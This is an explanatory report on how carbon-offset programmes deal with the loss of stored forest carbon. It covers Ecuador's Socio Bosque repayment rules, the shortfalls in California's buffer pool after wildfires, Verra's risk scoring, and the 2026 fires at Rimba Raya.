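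The Ministerio del Ambiente tightened the repayment terms twice. In 2008 it could ask an owner who left early for up to half of the money received. A year later it replaced this with a fixed scale that starts at 100% and falls with time in the programme. Both versions covered owners who left without breaking the main conservation rules. An owner who felled the forest would lose the contract and could face legal action for the damage, but the scale did not expressly apply. *Acuerdo N° 130* of September 2012, a separate order from the 2011 one with the same number, extended the scale to contracts that the ministry ends for clearing or repeated breaches.

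The table applies the 2012 scale to one hectare at US$30 a year. The fifth column shows the future payments the owner also gives up, discounted at 5%.

| Leaves at the end of year | Received so far | Share to repay | Repayment | Future payments lost | Total cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $150 | 100% | $150 | $311 | $461 |
| 10 | $300 | 75% | $225 | $232 | $457 |
| 15 | $450 | 50% | $225 | $130 | $355 |
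| 19 | $570 | 25% | $143 | $29 | $171 |

At this rate, the repayment never exceeds US$225 per hectare. The scale adds no interest, so an owner who leaves in year five has in effect had a free loan. For the first ten years, an owner who leaves loses at least as much in future payments as in the clawback. After year 20, an owner can decline to renew and clear the land without owing anything under the contract, though forest law still applies. The earliest contracts reach that point around the end of 2028.

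Because the ministry can end the whole contract over any felling, the repayment duty gives owners of large holdings a strong reason not to start clearing but only a weak reason to stop once the contract is lost. At the 2008 rates, a community with 12,000 hectares would receive US$40,000 a year and would have to repay US$300,000 if the contract ended after ten years. That is US$3,000 per hectare cleared if it cleared 100 hectares, but only US$25 per hectare if it cleared everything.

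Owners do not have to repay after a fire or other event outside their control if they report it. The ministry removes the burned area from the contract and keeps paying for the rest.

The owner has little protection if the ministry defaults. Under the manual, the ministry can end a contract by its own decision without compensating the owner, and it faces no penalty for paying late. When oil revenue fell in the mid-2010s, the government suspended payments to many participants, who were still bound by a 20-year contract and a possible repayment debt. If an owner stops believing that the money will come, the value in the fifth column of the table falls towards zero and only the clawback remains. The state would find it hard to justify collecting that from people it had failed to pay.

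According to La República, the ministry launched a new phase of the programme in July 2026, to run until 2029, and paid out US$1.5 million. That would be about 83 cents per hectare across all 1.8 million hectares, but this was one payout and may not be the full amount for the year.

### When a repayment duty deters

A clawback deters an owner only if the owner has the money, a court or agency can reach it, and the debt is larger than the profit from clearing. These conditions fit into one line. An owner does better by clearing when:

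**G > F + p × min(L, A)**

G is the profit from clearing, F is the value of the future payments the owner would lose, and L is the repayment due. A is the value of the owner's assets that the state could seize, and p is the chance that the state notices the clearing and collects. The most the state can collect is min(L, A), the smaller of L and A, because owners can't pay more than they have.

A Socio Bosque owner with 50 hectares who leaves after ten years would have to repay US$11,250. If the family has only US$5,000 that the state could seize, it can lose no more than that, so doubling the repayment to US$22,500 would not make clearing any less attractive. Economists call such a person judgment-proof. The loss of future payments matters more to this owner. The 50 hectares would still bring in payments worth about US$11,600 over the remaining ten years, and the ministry can withhold those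 without having to find or seize anything.

New Zealand comes closest to meeting all three conditions, at least when units are expensive. The profit from clearing a plantation is mostly a rise in the value of the land, which the owner cannot hide or move abroad. The plantations also tend to belong to businesses with assets at stake. In Ecuador, an owner can sell timber and spend the money within weeks, or clear land to grow food, which produces no cash to recover.

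Ecuador's ministry has considerable powers on paper. Once it demands repayment, the owner has 45 days to pay. After that, the ministry can use the state's compulsory collection powers to pursue the debt without first winning an ordinary lawsuit. It can check the forest by satellite and on foot, so p depends less on whether officials see the clearing than on whether they are willing to take a poor family's savings. Collecting from a foreign government would be even harder, since a sovereign state can usually refuse to pay.

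It is difficult to establish how often the three countries have demanded repayment or how much they have collected. New Zealand publishes ETS compliance records, and NZTA tells its staff that failing to comply would be a legal, financial and reputational risk. But an owner there who surrenders units has paid the normal price of clearing, which is little evidence of whether the state can collect from someone who refuses. Ecuador's manual requires a database on the condition of each forest, but not a public count of repayments. Even a low count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the threat of repayment deters clearing, that nobody enforces the duty, or that the enrolled owners never planned to clear.

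That last possibility is serious for Ecuador because the programme is voluntary. Owners of remote, steep forest give up very little by joining and have no reason to fear the repayment terms, while owners beside a new road have much more to gain from clearing and may stay out. The ministry tries to correct for this by prioritising land near roads and in areas with a history of deforestation, but it cannot make those owners apply.

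### The cost to poor landowners

The preamble to Socio Bosque's rules describes deforestation in poor rural areas as a survival strategy. A family with no other way to pay for food or medical care will probably clear its land even if the contract requires repayment, and will then be unable to repay. Such a family also has the most reason to fear the debt before it signs. Heavy liability can therefore keep out the people whose forest is most at risk, and do little to restrain those who join.

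The 50-hectare owner in the example above receives US$1,500 a year and could owe seven and a half years of payments at once. A wealthy owner can treat this as a business risk, but a poor owner's only insurance may be selling timber in an emergency, which a 20-year contract rules out. New Zealand recognised a milder version of the problem and let people who owned less than 50 hectares of older plantation apply for an exemption from the clearing charge if they gave up the free units.

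Socio Bosque softens its terms in some ways. Applicants on the national register of poor households have priority, and the smallest individual holdings can get the highest rate. If an individual owner dies, the contract ends and the repayment scale does not apply to the heirs. But every applicant needs a registered land title, which excludes many poor people whatever the repayment terms.

We would need data on who declined to join, and why, to tell how many people the repayment terms have kept out. The shortfall against the 3-million-hectare target doesn't show this, because the ministry admits new land only when it has the budget. The objection that the terms deter people is still strong enough to count against simply raising the penalty, because a bigger debt would make a family without savings more afraid to join without increasing the amount the state could recover from them.

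Withholding part of each payment until the contract ends would avoid having to collect repayments, but it would leave a poor family with less to live on in the meantime. A richer participant could instead post a bond at the start, as could a state paid to limit its AI development.

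## California's buffer pool and its wildfire losses

California imposes a repayment duty on owners who deliberately cut credited trees and uses a buffer pool to cover losses from fire, drought and disease. It has both because a repayment duty can deter an owner from clearing a forest but cannot stop a fire.

California caps the emissions of its large polluters, who must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit. They can replace a limited number of allowances with offset credits, about 80% of which come from forests. The forests can be anywhere in the continental United States or in parts of coastal Alaska. They earn credits mainly for holding more carbon than is usual in their region. State law requires offsets to be "permanent" but does not define the word. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the programme, decided it means at least 100 years.

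### How the pool works

A project's risk rating sets the share of its credits that CARB puts into the pool. In *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, Badgley and colleagues (2022) broke the rating into its parts and calculated how many credits each had contributed to the pool by January 2022.

| Risk | Share of a project's credits | Share of all contributions |
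|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2% to 4% | 19% |
| Disease and insects | 3% | 18% |
| Other natural disasters, such as wind, ice and flood | 3% | 18% |
| Financial and management failure | 1% to 9% | 44% |

CARB combines the parts by a formula instead of adding them, and the total is between 8.7% and 19.2% of a project's credits. Owners get a lower wildfire rating if they manage the land to reduce the danger. The financial rating falls to 1% for public or tribal land, and for land under a conservation easement, a legal restriction that binds later owners. The ratings don't vary by location, so a forest in upstate New York gets the same ratings as one in the dry West. Badgley and colleagues found no analysis justifying any of these rates.

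After a fire, the process has up to three steps:

1. The owner reports the loss and has 23 months to survey the remaining trees and submit a verified estimate.
2. CARB cancels one pool credit for each tonne lost, up to the number of credits the project has earned.
3. If the forest now holds less carbon than its reference level, CARB ends the project. As CarbonPlan (2022), a non-profit that analyses carbon offsets, explains, the pool must then give up as many credits as the project ever earned.

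Any credit in the pool can cover any kind of loss. The owner of a burned forest keeps the money from its credits, and the polluters who used those credits owe nothing.

The forest's "owner" must replace credits after deliberate felling. The rules define "owner" broadly enough to worry land trusts, which hold many of the easements. In CARB's *Appendix 5*, which collects comments and replies on its 2026 rule changes, the trusts complained that they could be liable for felling they had no power to prevent.

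Part of the pool exists to cover owners who go bankrupt and cannot meet this duty. Badgley and colleagues cite estimates that a company with the highest credit rating has about a 20% chance of defaulting within 100 years, and a company with a middling BBB rating has about a 60% chance. No project contributes more than 9% for financial and management risks.

The pool also insures much more carbon than projects' contributions are based on. A project earns credits only for carbon above its reference level, but a fire burns the rest of the forest too, and CARB counts those tonnes as losses. Badgley and colleagues examined 74 projects that had contributed 20.3 million of their first 121.2 million credits to the pool, or about 17%. The forests held 447.5 million tonnes of carbon that could burn, so the contributions would cover less than 5% of it.

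For example, a forest might hold 370 tonnes and have earned 100 credits, 17 of which went into the pool. A fire that releases a tenth of the carbon removes 37 credits from the pool, more than twice what the owner contributed. If the fire releases more than 100 tonnes, or 27% of the carbon, the forest drops below its reference level and the pool loses all 100 credits.

### How much loss a pool can bear

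Suppose that forests lose the same share of their remaining credited carbon every year. The total loss over a century is:

**Share lost in 100 years = 1 − (1 − yearly loss)^100**

| Yearly loss | Share lost in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.2% | 18.1% |
| 0.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 63.4% |

A pool that holds 8.7% of the credits can last a century only if yearly losses stay below about 0.09%. For a pool that holds 19.2%, the limit is about 0.21%. This simple estimate leaves out regrowth, which would make the pool last longer, and the uncredited carbon in the forest, which would have the opposite effect.

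A buffer pool large enough to cover the average loss may still run out if many forests burn at once. Suppose a pool covers 100 projects of equal size, each with a 10% chance of burning down within the century, and can replace 15 of them. On average, 10 will burn. If the fires are independent, the chance that more than 15 burn is only about 4%.

If the projects are instead in five regions of 20, and all the projects in a region burn together or not at all, each project still has a 10% chance of burning and an average of ten still burn. But a bad fire season in one region now destroys 20 projects and empties the pool. The chance that this happens in at least one of the five regions is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

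Adding projects solves the problem only if the projects are independent. With 1,000 independent projects and a pool ten times the size, the pool would almost never run out. With 1,000 projects in the same five regions, the chance of it running out is still 41%.

Real forests fall between the two cases. Drought can dry out several states at once, and a warming climate raises the danger across most of the West. In July 2026, drought and one region-wide lightning storm led to large fires in two projects in California's offset program, one in central Oregon and one in eastern Washington (Badgley 2026, *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects*).

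### The first decade of fires

Badgley and colleagues tested whether the pool, as it stood on 5 January 2022, could insure the projects enrolled on that date. Projects had contributed 31.0 million credits by then. The researchers laid maps of past fires over maps of the projects and found six projects that had burned badly.

CARB had verified the losses from two of the fires, in 2015 and 2018, and cancelled 1.1 million credits. The other four projects burned in 2020 and 2021, and CARB had not yet verified their losses, so the researchers estimated them. For two projects they used US Forest Service satellite maps of how many trees had died. No such maps existed for the other two, so they applied death rates from earlier fires in similar forests.

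The six projects lost an estimated 5.7 to 6.8 million credits in total. The higher figure assumes that more trees died in the worst-hit areas and that owners salvaged less timber. Projects had contributed about 6 million credits to the buffer pool to cover wildfire losses over 100 years. On these estimates, fires caused losses equal to 95% to 114% of those contributions in less than ten years.

The second part of the study looked at a loss that had mostly not happened yet. Sudden oak death is an invasive disease that kills tanoak, a tree of the California and Oregon coast that grows in 20 of the projects. The researchers tried three assumptions about how far it would spread:

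| Assumption | Credits lost | Share of the disease and insect reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tanoak dies in ten projects with cooler climates | 4.7 million | 82% |
| Half dies in 17 projects that also contain bay laurel, which spreads the disease | 6.3 million | 110% |
| 80% dies in all 20 projects | 9.1 million | 159% |

These figures are weaker evidence than the fires because they depend on assumed death rates. Still, volunteers had already found the disease inside one project, and all 20 projects were within 50 kilometres of a confirmed case.

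Using up the wildfire reserve does not empty the pool, because credits contributed for other risks can also cover fire losses. CarbonPlan said in 2022 that the pool was not about to collapse. It could last if the other reserves were larger than needed, but Badgley and colleagues saw no sign of that. When California designed the pool, it did not even list drought as a cause of forest death.

### The record since 2022

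CARB publishes the pool's balance every quarter. The balance grew for most of the programme's history and peaked at 31.64 million credits in the third quarter of 2023. It then fell by about 4.38 million in two quarters (Badgley 2024, *California's shrinking buffer pool*). Projects had added only 2.74 million in all of 2022 and 2023.

The balance had partly recovered, to 28.70 million credits, by 1 October 2025 (CARB, *Linked California and Québec Cap-and-Trade Programs Compliance Instrument Report*, 2025). By 2 July 2026 it had fallen to 27.92 million (CARB, *Linked California and Québec Cap-and-Invest Programs Compliance Instrument Report*, 2026). CARB issued about 7.9 million new forest credits during those nine months. At the usual rates, these would have added 0.7 to 1.5 million credits to the pool, which implies that CARB cancelled roughly 1.5 to 2.3 million.

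The largest known losses come from the Colville project in eastern Washington, which reported reversals totalling more than 5.5 million tonnes over three successive periods. In *Nearly a third of California's forest offset buffer pool has gone up in smoke* (2023), Badgley put the programme's total wildfire losses at nearly 11 million credits. Projects had contributed 33.5 million credits to the pool since it began, only 6.6 million of them to cover wildfire. By June 2025, the pool had lost nearly 40% of its credits to fire, according to CarbonPlan (2025).

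These figures allow a rough check against the table of yearly losses. CARB had issued about 222 million forest credits by October 2025, so a loss of 11 million in ten years is about 0.5% of that total a year. The true rate was higher, because far fewer credits existed for most of that decade. At 0.5% a year, fires alone would release 39% of the credited carbon in a century, about twice the highest buffer contribution any project makes. The decade included two record fire seasons, so it may be a poor guide to the average, but climate change is making such seasons more likely.

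The official balance can lag years behind the fires. The Warm Springs project in Oregon burned in 2020, and the reversal report its owner filed gave no estimate of the carbon lost (Badgley and Cullenward 2023, *Lionshead fire update*). Five years after the fire, there was still no public figure, although the rules allow 23 months (CarbonPlan 2025). CARB and the project's registry had told CarbonPlan that the owner reported the loss properly and that the details were not public for technical reasons. Tribal leaders formally closed a project in March 2026, several years after it burned, according to Carbon Pulse's *Tribe formally pulls California-registered forest carbon offset project destroyed by wildfire* (2026).

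Accounting for losses from the summer 2026 fires will probably be just as slow. Under the 23-month rule, the project owners may not have to submit verified figures until mid-2028. By 23 July, one fire had burned more than half of the Opal Mountain project in central Oregon. Badgley expected CARB to end the project and cancel more than 500,000 credits, about 2% of the pool. The Colville project was burning again, and Badgley expected it to lose at least as much.

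### Klamath East

In 2021 the Bootleg Fire burned nearly 100,000 acres of Klamath East, a project in southern Oregon. CARB approved the project's termination in March 2024. Badgley (2024), in *Think twice before resurrecting burned offset projects*, followed the credits:

| | Credits |
|---|---|
| Earned by the project | 1.14 million |
| Paid into the pool by the owner | 0.21 million |
| Kept by the owner | 0.93 million |
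| Cancelled from the pool after the fire | 1.14 million |
| Net cost to the pool | 0.93 million |

At average market prices, the credits the owner kept were worth about $14 million. Just over a month after the termination, the owner listed 87% of the land as four new projects. CARB had not approved the new projects when Badgley wrote about the case in November 2024.

CARB's forest rules usually bar land that has already been in a project from joining another, but make an exception if an unintentional reversal ended the first. Badgley accepts that this does not count the same carbon twice, because credits from other forests have replaced those lost to fire and the land no longer backs any earlier claim. But Badgley objects that the owner could collect a second large payment without returning any of the first. California has already paid the owner to change how the forest is managed, so it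 might get little extra carbon for paying again.

The new projects could also draw more credits from the pool than they contribute. Klamath East contributed about 18% of its credits. If a fire would destroy the whole project, that contribution covers the expected loss only when the chance of such a fire within a century is 18% or less. This land has already burned badly once, and the ratings don't account for that. An owner who can re-enrol after each fire also has less reason to avoid fire-prone land.

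### How large the pool would need to be

Past fires show that the pool was badly designed for the last decade, but not how large it should be for the next hundred years. Wu, Badgley and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate the size needed in *Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks* (*Nature*).

They combined measurements from the national forest inventory with satellite data, records of past disturbances and climate simulations. With these they estimated the chance that each area of forest in the contiguous United States would suffer a reversal at least once in 100 years, which they defined as losing 10% or more of its carbon. They ran the calculation both with and without climate change. UC Santa Barbara's *Carbon markets underestimate the risks U.S. forests face from climate change* gives the results for the share of the country where they projected a reversal:

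| Cause | Without climate change | With climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 10% | 33% |
| Drought | 19% | 21% |
| Insects | 23% | 25% |

The chance of a wildfire reversal within the century was at least 80% in large parts of Idaho, southern California, Arizona and New Mexico, but reversals were unlikely in Ohio and New York.

The researchers then used these risks to calculate how many credits each place would need in reserve, and applied this to 116 of California's projects. Tsinghua University, where Wu works, reports that these projects would need about 82.4 million credits, roughly 6.2 times what they have, which implies a current reserve of about 13 million. Under different assumptions about how hot the climate becomes, how severe the fires are, how much timber owners salvage and how well the forest regrows, the reserve was too small by a factor of between 2.2 and 8.0, with an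 average of 6.3.

The whole pool holds 27.9 million credits, more than the 13 million, because it also includes credits for other projects and for risks such as bankruptcy. Even if CARB used all of them for natural losses at these 116 projects, they would cover only about a third of the 82.4 million.

In Utah Public Radio's *Forest carbon credits may be underestimating climate risks, study finds* (2026), William Anderegg, the study's senior author, said the gap exists because projects contribute too few credits and many projects are in very risky places.

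Nobody can check a 100-year forecast yet, and the range from 2.2 to 8.0 is wide, but even at the low end the reserve would have to more than double. Badgley and Danny Cullenward worked on both this study and the 2022 one, so the two are not fully independent. Their methods are very different, though, because the 2022 study counted losses from actual fires and this one modelled future losses.

The Nature Conservancy, whose scientist Susan Cook-Patton co-wrote the study, draws a milder conclusion. It thinks CARB is on the right track and stresses that many forests recover after a disturbance. Wu and colleagues included the benefit of regrowth in their range. A UN panel has since drafted a risk tool that extends their method to the rest of the world, according to the Kleinman Center's *An Empirical Approach to Quantifying Forest Carbon Risks*.

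The three natural-risk ratings now add up to between 8% and 10% of a project's credits. Multiplying them by 6.3 for every project would raise that to between 50% and 63%, and few owners would join on those terms. If the ratings varied by location instead, owners in Ohio would contribute much less than owners in Idaho. Some of the riskiest forests would probably drop out. That is close to what the researchers want, since Anderegg hopes their maps will steer new projects towards places where the trees are likely to survive.

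### Can new projects keep the pool solvent?

The pool's defenders can point out that it has never run out of credits. Keith (2021), in *California ARB buffer mitigates current wildfire risk to forest carbon projects*, made this case for The Climate Trust, a non-profit that develops offset projects. Keith estimated that the big fires of 2020 and 2021 could take up to 6.8 million credits from the pool, which held more than 30 million from 143 projects in 23 states. New projects were adding credits every year, many of them in safer places such as coastal Alaska and the Northeast. Keith also noted that only about 1% of US forest land has a wildfire in any year.

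If 1% of the forest burns each year and each fire releases a tenth of the carbon where it burns, forests lose 0.1% of their carbon a year, or about 9.5% over 100 years. That is more than twice the highest buffer pool contribution for wildfire risk, which is 4% of a project's credits.

Keith is right that safer projects help but, as Badgley and colleagues reply, every new project also adds carbon that the pool must insure. A project that earns 100 credits and contributes 17 strengthens the pool only if it later loses fewer than 17.

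Wu and colleagues found a shortfall of about 69 million credits. Suppose CARB tried to fill it with projects so safe that, for every 100 credits they earned, they contributed ten more to the buffer pool than they would ever need. CARB would have to issue 690 million credits to such projects, three times as many forest credits as it has issued so far.

Recent growth has not kept up with losses. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the pool fell from 12.9% to 12.2% of all forest credits CARB has ever issued.

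New projects will also eventually stop joining the pool. California's legislature has extended the cap only until 2045, but a credit issued that year carries a promise to keep carbon stored until 2145. Unless lawmakers extend the programme again, the pool will have to cover any losses over that century with the credits it holds in 2045.

### What the regulator has changed

CARB had announced plans to reform the pool by November 2023, but it has still not changed the contribution rates. In May 2026 its board did adopt other changes to the programme, which CARB's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (2026) describes. CARB (2026) expected them to take effect on 1 September. Four of them affect reversals:

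- Owners who want the pool to cover a loss must have evidence of when it happened, such as dated satellite images.
- They cannot combine small losses, for example from a slow-moving disease, and claim them as one large reversal.
- Anyone selling land in a project must tell the buyer how many credits it has earned and that the duty to keep the carbon stored comes with it.
- When a polluter uses an offset credit, CARB will remove one allowance from the following year's budget, according to ICAP, an international forum of governments that run carbon markets.

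CARB says the first two only clarify existing rules. They should save the pool some credits by limiting which losses it covers. A project that slowly loses trees to disease would have to record the deaths in its own yearly accounts, so it would earn fewer credits. Anew, a developer with more than 25 projects in the programme, objected that CARB had consulted too little on the technical details and warned that it might stop investing in new forest projects there.

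The fourth change does the most to limit the damage from a failed credit. Previously, each offset let polluters emit a tonne more than the cap allowed, so if a forest burned and the buffer pool could not cover the loss, nothing made up for that tonne. Now each offset replaces an allowance, so total emissions under the cap stay the same whether or not the forest survives. The change does not cover the 170 million forest credits already in CARB's retirement account in July 2026.

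A 2025 state law, SB 840, requires CARB to update all its offset rules by 1 January 2029 and review them regularly after that. *Improving CARB Offset Protocols* (2026), a briefing on the law by the conservation group Pacific Forest Trust, proposes a second kind of forest credit, backed by permanent easements on land that the state would help to choose. Easements would reduce the risk of felling more than a contract does because they bind later owners, but they would not prevent fires.

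CARB could use the 2029 update to raise contributions and vary them by location. Rates that matched each new project's risk would stop the shortfall from growing, but existing projects would still need tens of millions of credits from another source.

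## Verra's pooled buffer and the 2026 fires at Rimba Raya

California's risk ratings don't depend on where a forest is. Verra, the largest private registry of carbon credits, gives every forest project its own score, based on factors including the local history of fires, the country's government and the developer's finances. A higher score means a larger contribution to Verra's buffer pool. In August 2026, fires broke out in one of Verra's biggest projects, Rimba Raya in Borneo, and none of the project's own buffer credits were available to cover the loss.

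### How Verra sets the contribution

The scoring rules are in Verra's *AFOLU Non-Permanence Risk Tool* (2023), version 4.2. AFOLU stands for agriculture, forestry and other land use. The developer scores its own project by judging what could go wrong over the next 100 years, and an auditor checks the evidence. There are three groups of risks:

| Group | What the developer scores | Project fails above |
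|---|---|---|
| Internal | Management, finances, what the land could earn in another use, and how long the project will last | 35 points |
| External | Land rights, consultation of local people, and quality of government | 20 points |
| Natural | Fire, pests, extreme weather, earthquakes and sea-level rise | 35 points |
| All three | | 60 points |

For each point in its risk rating, a project puts credits equal to 1% of its net carbon gain into the pool, so a project with 30 points contributes 30%. The lowest possible rating is 12, however safe the project looks.

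A project fails outright if, for example, it has no plan for managing risks or needs more than 20 years to break even. It also fails if its forest loses at least 70% of its carbon more than once every ten years. A failed project can't earn credits until the developer fixes the problem.

Project length usually adds the most points. A project with no legal duty to keep protecting the forest gets 25 points minus a fifth of its length in years. With a legal duty, it gets 25 minus a quarter of its length, and an agreement that binds for 100 years brings the score to zero. A 40-year project gets 17 points without a legal duty and 15 with one.

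For natural risks, the developer looks up the points for each kind of event, which depend on how often it happens and how much carbon it destroys. Precautions such as fire breaks halve the points, and a record of containing such events halves them again. The developer then multiplies the points for risks that climate change affects by between 1 and 1.4.

### One project under the old and new rules

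Verra (2023) made the new rules compulsory for new registration and verification requests from January 2024. They replaced version 4.0 of the *AFOLU Non-Permanence Risk Tool* (Verra, 2019). The table shows how a hypothetical 40-year rainforest project, with a legal agreement protecting the forest throughout, scores under both sets of rules.

| Risk | Facts | Version 4.0 | Version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
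| Management | Guards must keep loggers out; the team is experienced and has a risk plan | −2 | 0 |
| Finances | Breaks even in six years, with 60% of the money secured | 2 | 2 |
| Other land uses | Oil palm would earn 30% more; the legal agreement earns a deduction | 2 | 2 |
| Length | 40 years, with a legal duty | 10 | 15 |
| **Internal total** | | **12** | **19** |
| Land rights | The state leases out the land and has cancelled land titles in the region within 20 years; the legal agreement earns a deduction | 0 | 5 |
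| Local people | The developer consulted them, and they benefit | −5 | 0 |
| Government | Weak, but national climate and forest policies earn a deduction | 2 | 2 |
| **External total** | | **0 (raised from −3)** | **7** |
| Fire | Destroys 25% to 50% of the carbon every 25 to 50 years; the developer has cut fire breaks | 1 | 2 |
| Pests | Destroy 5% to 25% every 50 to 100 years | 1 | 2 |
| Drought | Destroys 5% to 25% every 25 to 50 years | 1 | 3 |
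| Earthquakes | Destroy less than 5%, once a century at most | 0 | 1 |
| Climate change | Adds 20% to fire, pests and drought | Not scored | 1.4 |
| **Natural total** | | **3** | **9.4** |
| **Rating, rounded up** | | **15** | **36** |

If the project has stored 100,000 tonnes, it puts 36,000 credits into the pool and can sell up to 64,000. Under the old rules it would have put in 15,000. Not every project's contribution would rise this much. Five of the extra points come from the government's record of cancelling land titles, which version 4.0 did not score separately. Another two come from the loss of the deduction for benefiting local people, which was worth five points but lowered the score by only two because the external total can't fall below zero. Verra dropped the deduction because its main standard now requires developers to engage with local people.

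Verra also raised the minimum rating from 10 to 12 and the minimum length of a new project from 30 years to 40. It made a risk plan compulsory instead of rewarding it with a deduction. A 60-year project with a legal duty now gets ten points for length, up from none under version 4.0.

Developers still have a lot of influence over their own scores. A forest that loses 70% of its carbon every 49 years gets 20 points for that risk, but only five if the interval is 50 years. The developer estimates the interval and may extrapolate from as little as 20 years of records. Verra requires a cautious estimate, but a developer who is unsure whether the interval is at least 50 years has a strong reason to say that it is.

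The climate factor is also easy to reduce. A developer who meets five of seven tests of "adaptive capacity" removes 40% of the increase. Much of the evidence can be paperwork that does nothing to stop a fire, such as a chart of staff responsibilities or a sustainability report.

### Late reports, refunds and projects that leave

Verra expects a developer to file a loss report within two years of detecting a loss. A management team that has missed this deadline before gets two extra points, so the invented project would have to put 2,000 more credits into the pool. An experienced team gets two points off, so its score doesn't change if the missed deadline is its only management problem. A separate rulebook, the Registration and Issuance Process, covers how Verra cancels and releases the pool's credits.

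Projects that avoid losses can get back some of their buffer credits. The *Guide to Carbon Credit Buffer Pools*, from the carbon credit rating company Sylvera, describes refunds of 15% of a project's buffer credits, starting at least five years after the auditor verified them. The invented project would get back 5,400 credits. These refunds partly answer the complaint by Balmford and colleagues that buffer pools pay owners nothing for preventing losses.

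Some projects combine many farms, each with its own contract. If a farm leaves and the developer can't keep monitoring it, the developer has to assume that all the farm's carbon is gone and report the loss.

It is harder to decide how many credits a project owes when the whole project stops reporting, because nobody is measuring the trees. ICVCM treats this as an avoidable reversal but has not said how large a reversal to assume. ICVCM's 2025 permanence report recommended that the project owe at least as many credits as it had put into the pool. The report's working group also discussed a stricter version, in which the programme would cancel as many credits as the project had ever issued.

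The milder version would barely penalize a departing developer. The invented project has already handed over its 36,000 buffer credits, so it would lose only the chance of a refund. If the owner then cleared the forest, the carbon behind those 36,000 credits would be gone too, and cancelling them would not help the buyers of the other 64,000. The stricter version would protect those buyers, but other projects in the pool would bear the loss.

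### The fires at Rimba Raya

Rimba Raya covers 47,237 hectares of peatland forest in south-central Borneo. A Hong Kong company, InfiniteEARTH, set up the project in 2011 to keep out oil palm plantations, which would have destroyed the forest and could have released the carbon in the peat beneath it. *Rimba Raya, the fifth largest offset project in the world, has burned* (Badgley, 2026) reports that the project has generated more than 33.6 million credits. Volkswagen bought 9 million of them in 2023.

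The project was in trouble before the fires. Indonesia's government revoked its licence in 2024, according to *The Rimba Raya REDD project has been severely burned* (Lang, 2026). Chris Lang writes REDD-Monitor, a newsletter that has long opposed forest offsets. A journalist who visited in 2014 found that the developers had not properly sought local people's consent before starting. In late 2024, a villager told the Austrian broadcaster ORF that the project had promised jobs, a medical centre and a school, but had delivered none of them.

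Southern Borneo dries out during El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, and has had bad fires during nearly every recent one. The 2026 El Niño is among the strongest on record. Badgley found from NASA satellite data that fires entered Rimba Raya in mid-August and burned a little over 25% of it. They were mostly under control by late November. Katingan, another large offset project in the region, looked relatively untouched.

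The satellites show where the forest burned but not how much carbon it lost. For that, Badgley used an earlier loss. A small part of the project burned in 2010 and 2011, and the developer reported losing 47.1 credits per hectare. If the new fires were equally severe:

**25% × 47,237 hectares × 47.1 credits per hectare = about 556,000 credits**

That is less than 2% of the credits the project has issued. The true figure may well be higher, and nobody will know it until someone surveys the ground. The 2010 and 2011 fires came mostly during La Niña, the opposite phase, which usually brings rain to Borneo. In a severe drought, peat can burn far below the surface.

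It is also unclear whether Verra will treat the fires as unavoidable. Its definition includes fire and drought, but damage by outsiders counts only if the developer could not have foreseen it. Another villager told ORF that people were still setting fires in the forest and the area burned almost every year. If people started the 2026 fires too, Verra could argue that the developer should have expected them and should replace the credits itself. Verra would have difficulty collecting those credits from a developer that has lost its licence.

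### Why the credits on hold matter

Rimba Raya has put 3.8 million credits into Verra's pool, equal to about 11% of those it has issued. By Badgley's estimate, that would cover the fires almost seven times over. The fires would have to destroy about 322 credits per hectare to use up that contribution.

Normally Verra would cancel some of those credits to cover the loss. But it had already placed all 3.8 million "on hold", which means they can't currently be used for this. Badgley doesn't know why, but suspects the project's legal problems. Lang reported in October 2025 that Verra had done the same with the Isangi forest project.

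Verra can still cancel buffer credits from other projects, since the pool is shared. Covering a loss of 556,000 credits would use less than 1% of the pool, so the hold is unlikely to leave buyers uncovered this time.

The larger problem is that a project's troubles tend to occur together. A developer that loses its licence may stop paying for patrols and firefighting, which makes a fire more likely to spread. If the same dispute freezes the project's buffer credits, the pool cannot use them just when a loss is most likely. Other projects then have to cover the loss, although their risk scores did not account for Rimba Raya's legal troubles.

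If Verra decided that Rimba Raya had stopped reporting for good, the working group's milder rule would cancel the 3.8 million credits on hold. The stricter rule would cancel 33.6 million, or about 44% of the pool in mid-2025.

Verra has rarely had to show how it uses the pool, so Badgley expects its handling of these fires to be revealing. On 2 December 2026, Lang reported no response from Verra.

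### Is the pool large enough?

Anderegg, Trugman and colleagues (2025), in *Current forest carbon offset buffer pool contributions do not adequately insure*, tested the part of Verra's score that covers natural risks. They used measurements from 125 tropical forest plots in several countries to set a realistic range of tree growth and death rates. They then used a forest growth model to estimate how much carbon a forest would lose if fires or other disasters struck at different intervals and with different severity, and compared those losses with the contributions in Verra's table.

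The contributions were too small in the large majority of cases, and some needed to be more than 11 times as large. The shortfall was largest for older forests, the kind that projects to prevent clearing usually protect.

The invented project shows how such a gap can arise. Fires destroy at least a quarter of its carbon every 25 to 50 years, so at least two are likely in a century. Under Version 4.2, this risk scores four points, or two once the project's fire breaks are counted. The forest regrows between fires, but right after each one at least 25% of its carbon is missing, and the project's buffer contribution for fire risk is about 2%. The rest would have to come from other projects or from credits set aside for other risks.

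*New research finds that Verra's buffer pool for REDD projects is way too small* (Lang, 2025) reports that Anderegg told *New Scientist* the reserve for natural risks needs to be at least double its present size. Anderegg added that, as far as anyone could tell, Verra's numbers had no scientific basis. Lang also cites a 2023 Berkeley Carbon Trading Project study, which found that 67 forest projects on Verra's registry had contributed an average of only 2% for all natural risks combined.

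Verra's spokesperson replied that the size of the pool reflected a "robust science-based risk assessment". The spokesperson added that the pool held 76 million credits and that Verra had used few of them.

The second point is weak evidence, because most of the projects are young and the score is meant to cover a century. Low use can also mean that developers are slow to report losses. California's pool looked healthy too until the large fires of 2020 and 2021.

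Verra has some better arguments. Anderegg and colleagues tested only the scores for natural risks, but most of the pool may come from points for other risks. In the invented project, natural risks account for only about a quarter of the rating. Verra's score also counts 100 years of losses, while a project can join with a plan for only 40. If Verra stops covering the forest after 40 years, the pool has fewer losses to compensate for than the score assumes, but only because later losses go uncompensated.

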